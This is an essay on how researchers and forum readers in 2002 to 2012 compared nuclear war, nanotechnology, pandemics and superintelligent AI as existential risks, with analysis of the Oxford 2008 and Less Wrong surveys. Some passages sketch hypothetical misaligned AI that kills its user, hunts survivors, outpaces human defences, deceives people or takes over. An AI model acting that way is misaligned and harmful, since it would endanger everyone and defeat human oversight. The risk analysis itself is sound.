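Of these threats, nuclear war had the strongest case for being likely. In his foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited at the Future of Humanity Institute, Rees complained that people worried about carcinogens in food and one-in-a-million train crashes, yet most had been "in denial" about the far greater risk of dying in a nuclear catastrophe. He thought a war with tens of thousands of bombs had become much less likely, though perhaps only temporarily, while the risk of a few going off in a regional conflict was growing.

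One of the book's contributors wrote on Econlib (2008) that after he finished reading it, only nuclear war worried him. He doubted that any of the other threats, including AI and nanotechnology, was more dangerous to him or his readers than air travel. He still thought they were worth studying. He reasoned that if a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-million lifetime risk to seven billion people has an expected cost of $70 billion, so a book chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of removing that risk is worth $70,000. His calculation counts only people alive today.

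Nuclear war was a weaker candidate for causing human extinction. Bostrom still included it among the possible causes, mostly because its effects were uncertain. Nobody could be sure that an all-out war would leave survivors, and the effects on the climate were poorly understood. Later arms races might produce larger arsenals than the Cold War did, since the world's plutonium stock was about ten times the amount that remained in warheads. Any survivors might also die out later under stone-age conditions.

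Readers of *Other Existential Risks* (2010), a post on Less Wrong, argued about whether such survivors could rebuild. One pointed out that people had already used up much of the oil and coal that a simple society could reach. Others replied that a new civilisation could burn plant matter, build dams and take refined metal from ruined cities. Another said that no society with colonial-era technology had ever fallen back to a pre-industrial level, and thought such a fall would require the deaths of more than 99 per cent of the population. That record is short and includes no global nuclear war, so it gives only modest reassurance.

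The question mattered a great deal to people who cared about the far future. One commenter, drawing on a paper by Bostrom, supposed that a disaster short of extinction would delay humanity's spread to the stars by 10,000 years. Reducing the risk of that disaster by 10 per cent would then be worth as much as reducing existential risk by 0.0001 per cent, a ratio of 100,000 to 1. The ratio follows if humanity's future lasts about a billion years, which is 100,000 times as long as the delay. With these weights, even a small risk of extinction outranks a large risk of a war from which humanity would recover.

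AI scored high on this criterion because a superintelligence able to kill most people could probably find the survivors and keep trying to kill them. A virus does not seek out people it has not reached, and a nuclear war ends when the missiles run out. One commenter added that a superintelligence could adapt to human defences faster than people built them, and wait for the best time to strike.

The threats also differed in whether they required malice. Bostrom thought that a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" might one day make a doomsday virus, but he also described an accident in which researchers at an Australian laboratory, trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice, produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. His AI disaster required no malice. In it, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns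 all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

Very few people want to destroy the world, but many organisations want a more capable computer. The commenter who worried about an adaptable AI noted that no large economic incentive brings humanity closer to an asteroid strike, a nuclear war or a massive pandemic, whereas work on AI would continue until someone succeeded. The difference in motives also offers some hope, because programmers who do not want to die, unlike terrorists, have every reason to follow safety advice that is clear and that they believe.

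As for neglect, Bostrom remarked in 2002 that there was more scholarly work on the life-habits of the dung fly than on existential risks. But some of these risks were reduced by work that people did for other reasons, as Carl Shulman, who also took part in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, noted in reply to the 2010 post. Governments pay for research against engineered diseases because an ordinary outbreak could kill many people, and they try to prevent nuclear war because of the casualties they expect. Both efforts also reduce the chance of extinction. In 2010 AI posed hardly any smaller dangers that would draw attention to the risk of extinction, although Shulman saw the beginnings of such attention in the new field of machine ethics, which military drones had helped to stimulate.

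### Bostrom's order of 2002

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom listed the ways humanity might go extinct suddenly, roughly from most to least probable. He put deliberate misuse of molecular nanotechnology first and nuclear war second. The third was the possibility that people live in a computer simulation that someone might shut down. A badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, a genetically engineered disease fifth and accidental grey goo sixth. The remaining entries were, in order, a category for anything unforeseen, physics disasters, natural disease, asteroid or comet impacts, and runaway global warming.

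He put nanotechnology first because he thought a replicator that could consume or poison the biosphere would be considerably easier to build than a worldwide system to stop it. There would probably be a period in which nobody could defend against one. He also thought a replicator would be harder to control than a nuclear weapon, since making it would not take rare isotopes or large factories that inspectors could find. He wrote much less about superintelligence and did not explain why he ranked it below nanotechnology or nuclear war.

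Bostrom said he meant the order "more to provide a basis for further discussion than to make any firm assertions". He gave no probability or date for any individual item. His subjective opinion was that it would be misguided to put the overall chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent.

The list also leaves out part of the danger from AI. Bostrom included a flawed superintelligence again among the "shrieks", futures in which humanity's successors achieve only a narrow part of what was possible. In another example, a small group controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values on the world. He thought such outcomes had substantial probability. The total risk from AI would include them as well as the fourth item, but he did not say how large it would be.

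Later readers sometimes ignored these qualifications. The forum post *Our society lacks good self-preservation mechanisms* presents the list as the risks that Bostrom considered "most likely". It leaves out the simulation and the unforeseen dangers, which moves AI up to third place, and it includes resource depletion in the same list, though Bostrom had put it in a different category.

He also did not recommend spending money in the order of his list. He suggested more funding for tracking asteroids, which he ranked near the bottom, because the work was fairly cheap. He ranked nuclear war near the top, but wrote that a vast literature on it already existed and that he had nothing to add.

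### Molecular manufacturing and arms races

Phoenix and Treder (2008) made the fullest case in this period for nanotechnology as a catastrophic risk, in *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. According to the chapter's abstract, most nanoscale technologies do not seem to pose significant global catastrophic risks. Phoenix and Treder thought molecular manufacturing was the exception and might pose several risks "of global scope and high probability".

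Grey goo was not Treder and Phoenix's main concern. Their chapter's list of contents puts it last among the dangers, under its formal name, ecophagy, after economic disruption, destructive global government, radically enhanced intelligences and environmental damage. That order may not be a ranking, but their conference abstract, *Small Machines, Big Choices*, lists an arms race leading to global war first and does not mention grey goo. They thought the dangers were serious enough that some form of international regulation might be necessary.

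In 2002 Bostrom had described two kinds of instability that might make such an arms race worse than the nuclear one. In the first, each side has a strong incentive to build more weapons whatever the other does. In the second, each side gains by attacking first, so a crisis can become a war even if neither side wanted one. Some writers thought molecular manufacturing would make both worse than nuclear weapons had.

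The main reason is that a factory able to copy itself could expand production very quickly. Suppose two countries build such factories, each country's total doubles every week, and one country starts six weeks earlier. By the time the second country has its first factory, the first has 64. Its weapons would cost little beyond raw materials, energy and design. The leader would be tempted to attack before its rival caught up, and the rival would be tempted to attack before the gap widened. A nuclear programme, by contrast, takes years and needs large plants, which gives other countries time to notice and respond.

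A grey goo accident would be easier to prevent than deliberate misuse. Bostrom suggested that engineers could avoid self-replication altogether, make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, keep them in sealed spaces, or design them so that almost any copying error stopped them working. But he doubted that armies would always take such precautions. Nuclear engineers could have built only power stations, yet countries ended up with large arsenals on hair-trigger alert. Military nanotechnology might carry similar risks of accident, so the distinction between grey goo and deliberate misuse is less sharp than his list suggests.

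The economic danger was less familiar. In *Next Big Thing*, an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Treder quoted Hanson on what would happen once machines could do almost all the tasks that people do. The economy could double in a month, a week or even less, because growth would no longer depend on the number of workers. Wages would fall along with the price of machines. Shareholders in the firms that made the machines would become very rich, but people with only their labour to sell might die.

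Treder counted this disruption as a major risk of molecular manufacturing. But the machines in Hanson's example take over human work, which requires something close to human intelligence as well as cheap production. A very good factory would replace many manufacturing workers, but not lawyers or teachers. The disruption is therefore at least as much a risk of AI, which shows how hard it was to rank the two threats separately.

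### Hanson's doubts about local factories

The arms race argument depends on someone gaining a large advantage quickly. Hanson had raised the contrary view in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, a message he sent to a futurist mailing list in November 2003 to start a discussion before a conference. According to what he called "an easy simple opinion", manufacturing would slowly become more precise and automated, as it had for centuries, and nanotechnology would have few social effects of its own.

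Phoenix (2003) replied that technologies improve at different speeds. Computers took off when engineers invented the transistor, and could not have done so with vacuum tubes. Another reply quotes an earlier message that lists a local factory able to copy itself within a year as one possibility. According to that message, the first company or military power to develop one might gain a large, sudden cost advantage, though its size would depend on how much production had cost just before.

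Hanson returned to the subject on 2 December 2008 during his debate with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had argued that a group with molecular factories could make its own parts and collect its own energy, and so could improve quickly without the rest of the economy, whereas Engelbart's team had needed other firms to supply its chips and electricity. In *Whither Manufacturing?*, according to a later Less Wrong summary, Hanson answered that there was no general reason to expect nanotechnology to cause a boom in local production. Where companies make things depends on whether large plants save more than they lose.

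A large plant can spread its fixed costs over many products and employ specialists, while a small one nearby saves transport and time. Hanson gave the example of computing in the 1970s, when many people expected everyone to share a few huge machines because processing was cheaper on them. They overlooked the administrative cost of sharing, and users bought personal computers instead. Molecular factories could end up large or small for similar reasons, and nobody could predict which just from how precisely they placed atoms.

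A reader of the summary thought this missed the most important possibility. A minivan-sized machine that could make almost anything, including its own parts, would do much more than shorten delivery times. People could send a few to the Moon and have them turn it into useful products. On Earth, the reader expected small cities to have one or two of the machines each, because licensing fees and regulations would keep them out of people's garages.

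Hanson's argument is strongest against the idea that a small group could cut itself off from the economy and overtake it. It is weaker against an arms race between states, because a government that expects a war may pay extra to avoid depending on its rivals. Yudkowsky conceded that a machine might make 90 or 99 per cent of itself and still need a part from outside, so several countries could approach full self-replication together. He was willing to believe that progress in nanotechnology might be gradual, mainly because useful products would still be difficult to design after they became easy to make.

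### Whether AI or nanotechnology should come first

If both superintelligent AI and nanotechnology were coming, the order in which they arrived might matter more than which was more dangerous. Bostrom thought that nobody could permanently ban a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could speed up some technologies and slow down others. He called this "differential technological development" and recommended building defences before the weapons they were meant to stop.

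He wanted superintelligence to be developed early. He argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point, and that a superintelligence that turned out well would reduce other risks. It could advise governments and speed up research on nanotechnology, which would shorten the delay between dangerous replicators and defences against them. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe, and might make it more dangerous, since molecular machines could build extremely powerful computers. Yudkowsky expected that someone with such computers would create an unfriendly AI by brute force, without understanding how it worked.

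Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each technology has a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity if it arrives first, and that a friendly AI would cut the later risk from nanotechnology to 2 per cent. If AI comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.98, or 78.4 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first and the risk from AI stays the same, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. Developing nanotechnology first gives better odds only if people use the delay to bring the risk from AI below 2 per cent.

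The result changes with the assumptions:

| Change to the invented figures | Survival with AI first | Survival with nanotechnology first |
|---|---:|---:|
| No change | 78.4% | 64% |
| Friendly AI cuts the later nanotechnology risk only to 15% | 68% | 64% |
| Powerful new computers raise the later AI risk to 30% | 78.4% | 56% |
| Delay cuts the later AI risk to 1% | 78.4% | 79.2% |
| Hurrying to finish AI first raises its risk to 40% | 58.8% | 64% |
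| AI risk is 50% if faced first and 35% after a delay | 49% | 52% |

The example assumes that an AI that does not destroy humanity will protect it. But the first advanced AI might be harmless because it is not very powerful, or because its makers tightly restrict it. It would then do little about nanotechnology, and it would make no difference which technology came first. The example also assumes that the two risks are equal. Someone who thinks AI is much more dangerous than nanotechnology, as Yudkowsky came to think, has more reason to want extra time to prepare for AI.

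With the original figures, hurrying AI development stops being worthwhile if it raises the risk from AI above about 35 per cent. So even someone who wants friendly AI to arrive before nanotechnology has a reason to slow AI development if its makers are not ready.

Bostrom allowed one exception to developing superintelligence before nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would make it much easier to scan a human brain and run a copy of its mind on a computer, which he called uploading. If superintelligence would be safer when developed from such a copy, nanotechnology should perhaps come first. The copy would start with human values, but Bostrom also described a single upload that improves itself, takes over and imposes its own preferences on everyone else.

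The same calculation doesn't fit nuclear war, because that risk accumulates every year and doesn't depend on a future invention. If the chance of a catastrophic nuclear war is 0.5 per cent a year, the total chance is about 10 per cent over 20 years and 22 per cent over 50. A friendly AI that arrived in 20 years could remove much of the later risk, but people would still face the 10 per cent risk before then.

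### The missing quantitative comparison

*Other Existential Risks* made a similar point against the Singularity Institute. It accepted that a friendly AI would help with other dangers, but said human-level AI might be so far away that people had to deal with those dangers first. Its larger complaint was that the institute had, as far as the author knew, published no analysis to support its apparent claim that research on friendly AI and work against unsafe AI were the best ways for an organisation of its size to prevent an existential disaster. Such an analysis would need to estimate what work on AI and work on other risks would each achieve, and compare the two.

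The author also rejected several quick arguments for putting AI first. Yudkowsky had said that a superintelligence would arrive in "one to ten decades", probably towards the lower end. The author agreed that this would settle the matter if true, but had seen no detailed reason to believe it. Neglect was not a sufficient reason either, since a problem may get little attention because people know they can do nothing about it. And a disaster that left survivors could still be an existential risk if it permanently stopped humanity from recovering. The author thought that the institute could credibly put AI first, but not with confidence, and preferred to collect more information about all the risks.

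One reader, who studied how the brain computes, replied that AI was both a larger and a more neglected threat than the others. This reader put the danger from AI at between 10 and 50 per cent, far above any other existential risk, but admitted to being biased and to knowing too little to judge grey goo. The reader argued that even if AI was not the largest risk, so few people worked on it that an extra hour or dollar might achieve the most there.

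On timing, Shulman replied that the period from 2010 to 2100 was one and a half times as long as the history of AI up to then. He added that computers would keep getting cheaper, which would allow more experiments and attract more researchers, and that better brain imaging might show how the brain worked. These are reasons to take the possibility of AI this century seriously, but they do not show that work on AI would do more good than work on pandemics.

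Another commenter proposed a formula for the missing comparison, based on the probability that a risk causes an existential disaster, the amount already spent on it, and how much the risk would fall if spending rose by 1 per cent. As an invented example, suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the world spends $1 million a year on preventing it, and spending 1 per cent more would reduce the risk by one part in 10,000. An extra $10,000 would then lower the chance of disaster by 0.001 percentage points. If nuclear war has a 1 per cent chance, the world spends $1 billion, and spending 1 per cent more would reduce the risk by one part in 1,000, the same reduction would take an extra $10 million.

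In this example, AI is a thousand times better value, mainly because so little money was going to it. But the conclusion also depends on how much extra research would help, which nobody had measured in 2010. If the research achieved nothing, AI would be the worst choice, however large and neglected the problem was. A critic in the same discussion said the numbers would be guesses for nearly every risk except asteroids. Another reader thought it was useful to explain why one risk seemed more probable than another, even without exact figures.

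The post was right that the institute needed a comparison to support such a strong claim. The institute's critics also needed one to argue that nuclear war or resource shortages should come first. The author admitted that nobody had enough information to settle the question. In a note added in February 2014, the author wrote that the institute had changed substantially and that the criticisms no longer applied.

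### The decline of molecular nanotechnology as a separate concern

Over the following years molecular nanotechnology lost its place near the top of such lists, partly because it did not arrive. In 1986 Drexler had predicted molecular assemblers within 30 years, according to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a later post about what went wrong. They would have worked roughly like fast 3D printers that placed every atom precisely. By 2016 nobody had built one, and "nanotechnology" mostly referred to other things.

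A failed forecast does not prove that the technology is impossible. The post asked why the military had not funded it. Its author had once thought that credible fears in 2001 that al-Qaeda was researching nanotechnology would have led to its development by the time he wrote, but he changed his mind after reading about the Manhattan Project and seeing how the world responded to COVID. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson agreed that physical law allows molecular manufacturing with vastly improved abilities and costs, but complained that Drexler reasoned poorly about its social consequences.

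In 2014 the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed Phoenix while investigating the risks of what was by then known as atomically precise manufacturing, and published notes as *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014*. Its review, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), found no consensus on whether the technology was feasible. A few small non-profits worked on it explicitly, and universities paid it little attention, although they were active in related fields such as DNA nanotechnology.

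This should have made nanotechnology an attractive cause for donors looking for neglected problems. But GiveWell was highly uncertain how to weigh the risks and benefits of speeding up the technology, and unsure whether policy research would be effective while experts disagreed about feasibility. A donor might fund research that hastened the danger, or rules about machines that nobody could build. AI had faced a similar objection in the 2000s, but AI systems kept improving and came into wide use, which gave researchers something to test, while molecular manufacturing remained a proposal.

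The argument about order also gave people who expected superintelligence within a few decades less reason to work on nanotechnology directly. If a superintelligence arrived first, it might develop molecular machines far sooner than people would. A friendly one could build defences and an unfriendly one could use the machines as weapons, so the outcome would depend mainly on the AI.

In arguments from 2025 and 2026, molecular nanotechnology appears mostly as a tool that a superintelligent AI might use. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares include molecular machines among the things a superintelligence might build. The case for AI risk does not depend on them, since an AI could also act through computer networks, robots, engineered viruses or people it had paid or deceived. But without molecular machines, it would probably need human factories and workers for longer,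 giving people more time to notice what it was doing and stop it.

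## How risk specialists and futurist readers ranked the threats

Bostrom put no probabilities on the individual items in his 2002 list, and a critic of the Singularity Institute complained in 2010 that it had published no analysis comparing AI with other dangers. In 2008, however, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, a colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, collected numerical guesses from people at the institute's conference in Oxford. From 2009, Less Wrong and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also polled their readers. These were all convenience samples of people who happened to be present or chose to answer, so the results describe only the respondents.

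### The Oxford survey of 2008

In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants for their best guess at the chance of disasters from eight causes before 2100. For each cause, they asked about three levels of severity: at least a million deaths, at least a billion deaths, and human extinction. They also asked for the overall chance of extinction before 2100.

The conference hosted leading experts on different threats and scholars from many other disciplines, according to the notice in the Oxford Martin School's *Conference*. IEET's *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008) gives one of the event's purposes as bringing together contributors to the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Many attendees had therefore thought hard about at least one of the threats, but few could have been experts on all eight.

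The table gives the median answer to each question, which is the middle one when the answers are ordered from lowest to highest. A few extreme answers have little effect on it.

| Cause of death before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
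| The single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| The single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

Superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons tied for first place as causes of extinction. This partly matches Bostrom's 2002 ranking, which also put nanotechnology weapons first and accidents with replicators much lower. But Bostrom ranked nuclear war second, above AI, while the median participant thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone.

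As a potential cause of a million deaths, AI ranked seventh of the eight causes, ahead only of nanotechnology accidents. As a potential cause of a billion deaths, it tied for fifth with natural pandemics. A journalist could have used the same table to report that experts ranked AI as the greatest threat or that they ranked it near the bottom.

### Why the order depends on severity

Every disaster that kills everyone also kills at least a billion people, and every disaster that kills a billion also kills at least a million, so a consistent respondent's estimates cannot rise from left to right across the table. How steeply they fall depends on the kind of disaster.

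The median estimates for natural pandemics fall the most steeply as the death toll rises, from 60 per cent for one that kills a million people to 0.05 per cent for one that kills everyone, a factor of 1,200. A new strain of ordinary influenza can kill a million people. Killing a billion would take something much worse than the influenza of 1918, and to kill everyone, a pandemic would have to reach isolated populations and kill even people with natural resistance.

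The estimates for AI only halve between a million deaths and extinction. The question concerned superintelligent AI, not faulty software in general, so few of the accidents that might kill a million people could count. A superintelligence that wanted the resources people depend on would have no reason to stop after a million deaths, or a billion. Someone who accepted Yudkowsky's argument would expect it to cause few deaths or to kill everyone, with little chance of anything in between.

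Baum (2020) noted in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* that the probability of a global catastrophe is linked to its severity, and that anyone estimating the probability has to account for the severity. The Oxford table illustrates this, because none of its three rankings is the single correct one. A health ministry planning for the next few decades might reasonably use the first column, while someone mainly concerned with the survival of the species would use the last.

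The figures also allow a rough test of whether AI matters only to people who give great weight to future generations. If each disaster kills the minimum number for its category, extinction kills all 6.7 billion people alive in 2008, and the medians in each row are treated as one person's answers, then the expected number of deaths from AI is about 335 million. Nearly all of that comes from the 5 per cent chance of extinction. War of all kinds ranks first, at about 530 million expected deaths, compared with 385 million for nanotechnology weapons, 214 million for an engineered pandemic and 157 million for nuclear war.

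AI ranks third on this measure, even though the measure gives no value to anyone born later. Someone who cared only about the living could therefore dismiss AI only by rejecting the 5 per cent estimate. One contributor to *Global Catastrophic Risks* took this position, writing on Econlib that only nuclear war worried him.

### From a billion deaths to extinction

Dividing the median for extinction by the median for a billion deaths roughly estimates how likely each disaster is to cause human extinction if it kills a billion people.

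- For superintelligent AI the ratio is 5/5, or 1.
- For nanotechnology weapons it is 5/10, or 0.5.
- For an engineered pandemic it is 2/10, or 0.2.
- For nuclear war it is 1/10, or 0.1.

A single person who gave these answers would think that an AI disaster that killed a billion people was certain to end in extinction, but that nine in ten nuclear wars of that size would leave survivors. This fits the argument that a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear war, could hunt for survivors.

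But the ratio of two medians can differ greatly from the median of the individual ratios. For example, one respondent might give AI a 4 per cent chance of killing a billion people and a 0.4 per cent chance of killing everyone, a second might answer 5 per cent to both questions, and a third might answer 50 per cent and 5 per cent. The median answer to each question is 5 per cent, so the ratio of the medians is 1. Yet two of the three respondents think that only one in ten such disasters would end in extinction, so the median of their ratios is 0.1.

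Anyone with the individual questionnaires could calculate the ratio for each person and settle the matter. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted the individual answers to each question separately, as grey dots, so a reader cannot tell which dots belong to the same respondent. People also tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so someone who thought extinction was slightly less likely than a billion deaths might still have written 5 per cent for both.

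### Whether the separate risks add up to 19 per cent

The overall figure of 19 per cent can be checked against the separate causes. If the eight causes were independent, humanity would have to escape each of them in turn, so the chance of surviving them all would be the product of the separate chances of survival:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997 ≈ 0.836

The combined risk of extinction would then be about 16 per cent, close to 19 per cent. The remaining three percentage points could cover causes that Sandberg and Bostrom did not list, such as an asteroid or something nobody had thought of.

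The categories overlap, which makes the agreement less impressive. "All wars" includes nuclear wars, so the calculation counts nuclear war twice. Removing the separate entry for nuclear war lowers the total only slightly, to 15.6 per cent. The overlap between wars and nanotechnology weapons has a larger effect, since armies would presumably use those weapons in wars. If the 5 per cent for those weapons already covers every war that could cause extinction, the combined figure is about 12 per cent.

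Participants gave all wars together a 4 per cent chance of causing extinction, but gave nanotechnology weapons 5 per cent. Both estimates can be right only if someone might use the weapons outside a war, for example in a terrorist attack. The discrepancy may also have arisen because different people answered each question, since they could skip some, or because participants did not check their answers for consistency, as people rarely do when filling in an informal questionnaire at a conference.

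The causes are unlikely to be independent. A war could lead to the release of an engineered virus, and a government that feared defeat might rush to use an AI before anyone knew whether it was safe. Combining the medians of separate questions also does not give the median of people's totals. The result of 16 per cent shows only that the answers were roughly consistent as a set.

### What Sandberg and Bostrom warned about and what they left out

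Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had excluded blank answers, although some might have meant zero probability rather than no opinion. They also expected several cognitive biases, as well as optimism and pessimism, to affect the figures.

Blank answers could greatly affect the results for AI. Suppose nine people answer the question on extinction with 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent, giving a median of 5. If four others leave it blank because they think the idea is absurd, counting them as zeros lowers the median to 3. An astronomer who dismissed superintelligence might well have skipped that row but filled in the one on nuclear war. Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many blanks each question had, so nobody can correct for this.

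They also didn't report the number of respondents or the response rate. They didn't break the answers down by field, which would have shown whether the specialists in nuclear weapons or disease agreed with the people who had come to talk about AI. They also didn't say whether participants filled in the form before or after hearing Yudkowsky, Treder and Phoenix speak.

Readers of Less Wrong later disagreed about which way the choice of participants had biased the estimates. One argued that people who travel to a conference on catastrophes are likely to expect catastrophes. Others answered that the participants knew the most facts, and that most of them worked on asteroids, nuclear weapons, disease and other subjects besides AI. Even so, AI accounted for more than a quarter of the median total.

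Both sides had a point, but general gloominess would raise every figure in the table and would not by itself put AI above nuclear war. The choice of questions is more likely to have distorted the ranking. The organisers asked about two kinds of nanotechnology disaster and two kinds of nuclear disaster, but not about climate change or asteroids. Participants who thought those risks important had to write them in. Several added a totalitarian world government, climate disasters, resource shortages and unknown threats. Others named electromagnetic pulses, physics experiments, genocide and contamination brought back by space probes.

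The questions also differed in which deaths they counted. The AI question covered all deaths from AI before 2100, while the pandemic questions covered only deaths from the single biggest pandemic. Three pandemics that each killed 400 million people would therefore not meet the one-billion threshold, although together they would kill 1.2 billion.

The survey also had no question on whether superintelligent AI would exist by 2100. Two people could both put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent for different reasons. One might be sure that superintelligent AI will arrive and give it a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. The other might give it only a 10 per cent chance of arriving, but a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone if it does. The second person has much more reason to want research on friendly AI before anyone builds superintelligent AI, but less reason to think the matter urgent.

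The 5 per cent covers only extinction, not the "shrieks" that Bostrom thought a flawed superintelligence might also cause. A participant who shared his view would have put the existential risk from AI higher than the extinction risk, possibly much higher.

In the last part of the questionnaire, participants gave recommendations for policymakers. Several wanted nuclear disarmament, or at least arsenals too small to threaten humanity's existence, along with smaller stocks of highly enriched uranium and weapons that are harder to launch by accident. Participants showed much interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology and in better detection of all kinds of threats, and some discussed a global body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to study catastrophic risk.

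Some participants proposed that governments avoid funding AI and nanotechnology, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure that the technologies were in the right hands and could help against other dangers. Participants agreed least on what to do about these two technologies, which had tied for first place as routes to extinction, and their answers gave governments more to act on about uranium.

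### The Less Wrong surveys

Less Wrong grew out of a blog that Yudkowsky and Hanson had both written for, and its central text was the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of posts on reasoning. Its readers seemed more likely than any others to rank AI as the top threat.

A contributor writing under the name Yvain ran the site's early surveys and reported the first, which had 166 respondents, in *Survey Results* in May 2009. The respondents' median estimate was an 80 per cent chance that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe that killed more than 90 per cent of people. Of the 114 who had an opinion about the Singularity, 85 preferred Yudkowsky's version to Hanson's. Yvain reported no ranking of disasters, but he may have asked for one, since he left out a few questions that he could not work out how to analyse.

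In November 2011, he asked participants which disaster they thought "most likely to wipe out greater than 90% of humanity before the year 2100", and 1,090 people took part. He used the same wording a year later and received 1,195 responses.

| Disaster | Votes in 2011 | Share | Votes in 2012 | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Engineered pandemic | 194 | 17.8% | 272 | 23% |
| Unfriendly AI | 180 | 16.5% | 160 | 13.5% |
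| Nuclear war | 151 | 13.9% | 155 | 13.1% |
| Ecological or environmental collapse | 145 | 13.3% | 171 | 14.5% |
| Economic or political collapse | 134 | 12.3% | 137 | 11.6% |
| Natural pandemic | 89 | 8.2% | 99 | 8.4% |
| Nanotechnology | 46 | 4.2% | 49 | 4.1% |
| Asteroid | 46 | 4.2% | 43 | 3.6% |

The 2011 share for ecological collapse is corrected from the 12.3 per cent that Yvain printed in *2011 Survey Results*, because 145 of 1,090 is 13.3 per cent. He probably copied the figure by mistake from the next item in his list, for which 12.3 per cent is correct. The votes in the 2011 column total 985, so about a tenth of the respondents chose none of these disasters.

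In 2011 unfriendly AI was only 14 votes behind engineered pandemics, too small a gap to mean much. Yvain called pandemics "the overwhelming leader" because he combined the natural and engineered kinds, which together received 283 votes, or 26 per cent. In 2012 engineered pandemics alone led AI by 112 votes, and environmental collapse had also overtaken AI. More than half of those who answered the 2012 question about earlier surveys had not taken one, so the change does not necessarily mean that anyone had changed their mind.

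Nanotechnology did much worse on Less Wrong than at Oxford. It got about as many votes as asteroids, whereas at Oxford nanotechnology weapons had tied with AI as a cause of extinction and with engineered pandemics as a cause of a billion deaths. Some of the difference comes from how the question was asked. Each person had one vote, so a danger that everyone ranked second would get none. If every respondent thought that an engineered pandemic had a 6 per cent chance of killing nine-tenths of humanity and AI had a 5 per cent chance, pandemics would receive every vote. AI's 16.5 per cent is therefore the share of respondents who chose it, not an estimate of its probability.

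Yvain's threshold was also different, since killing 90 per cent of the seven billion people alive in 2011 falls between the second and third of the Oxford severity levels. AI would probably have done better if Yvain had asked about extinction, because the ratios in the Oxford survey suggest that pandemics and nuclear wars are more likely than AI to leave survivors. Readers pointed out in 2012 that the question did not match Bostrom's definition of an existential risk either, since humanity might recover fully from a disaster that killed 95 per cent of people.

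Less Wrong readers also estimated the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe until 2100, and their median answer was 80 per cent in 2009, 2011 and 2012. The implied 20 per cent chance of disaster includes catastrophes with hundreds of millions of survivors, which the 19 per cent figure from Oxford excludes. Less Wrong readers therefore probably thought extinction somewhat less likely than the specialists did.

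It is unclear how carefully people arrived at such numbers. In the comments on the *2011 Less Wrong Census Survey*, a mathematician said they had no idea how to calculate any of the probabilities and had kept the first numbers that seemed plausible. Another respondent warned that some people would type 0.5 to mean 50 per cent and others to mean half of one per cent. Questions that offered a list of disasters avoided that problem.

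### Whether closeness to the community led people to choose AI

One reader thought the 2011 result looked bad for the Singularity Institute. Of the respondents, 38.5 per cent had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences, but only 16.5 per cent thought unfriendly AI was the most likely catastrophe. The reader suggested that either the institute had explained itself badly, the subject was too hard, or the respondents were right. Someone replied that if 83.5 per cent had chosen AI, critics would have seen it as a sign of groupthink.

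Other commenters noted that the question was about the most likely disaster, not the most worrying one. Someone who thought an AI disaster was half as likely as nuclear war but a thousand times worse would have to choose something other than AI. So would someone who expected no superintelligence before 2100, however dangerous they thought it would eventually be. Another commenter imagined a case in which other dangers were sure to kill everyone by 2100 unless a friendly AI prevented it. Unfriendly AI might then be an unlikely cause of death, but friendly AI would still be the most important thing to work on.

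A comment on *2011 Survey Results* examined whether people closer to the community answered differently. It measured closeness by combining the points other users had given a person's posts, how much of the Sequences the person had read, and how long they had been in the community. The analysis covered the 822 respondents who answered at least one probability question and used percentages. Those with stronger ties were more likely to choose unfriendly AI, expected the Singularity sooner and thought a catastrophe by 2100 more likely. In each case, a link at least as strong would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

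The link may exist because people read Yudkowsky's arguments and found them convincing, or because they picked up the opinions of those around them. People who already worried about AI may also have been more inclined to stay and read. A one-time survey cannot separate these explanations, which would require surveying the same people repeatedly.

Members with stronger ties to the community gave a lower chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future doctors would revive people frozen after death. This counts against the idea that members simply adopted the community's favourite beliefs, since Yudkowsky had promoted cryonics too, and many of these members had signed up for it or were considering it. They seem to have thought cryonics was worth doing without thinking it likely to succeed, and many of them may have thought about research on friendly AI in the same way.

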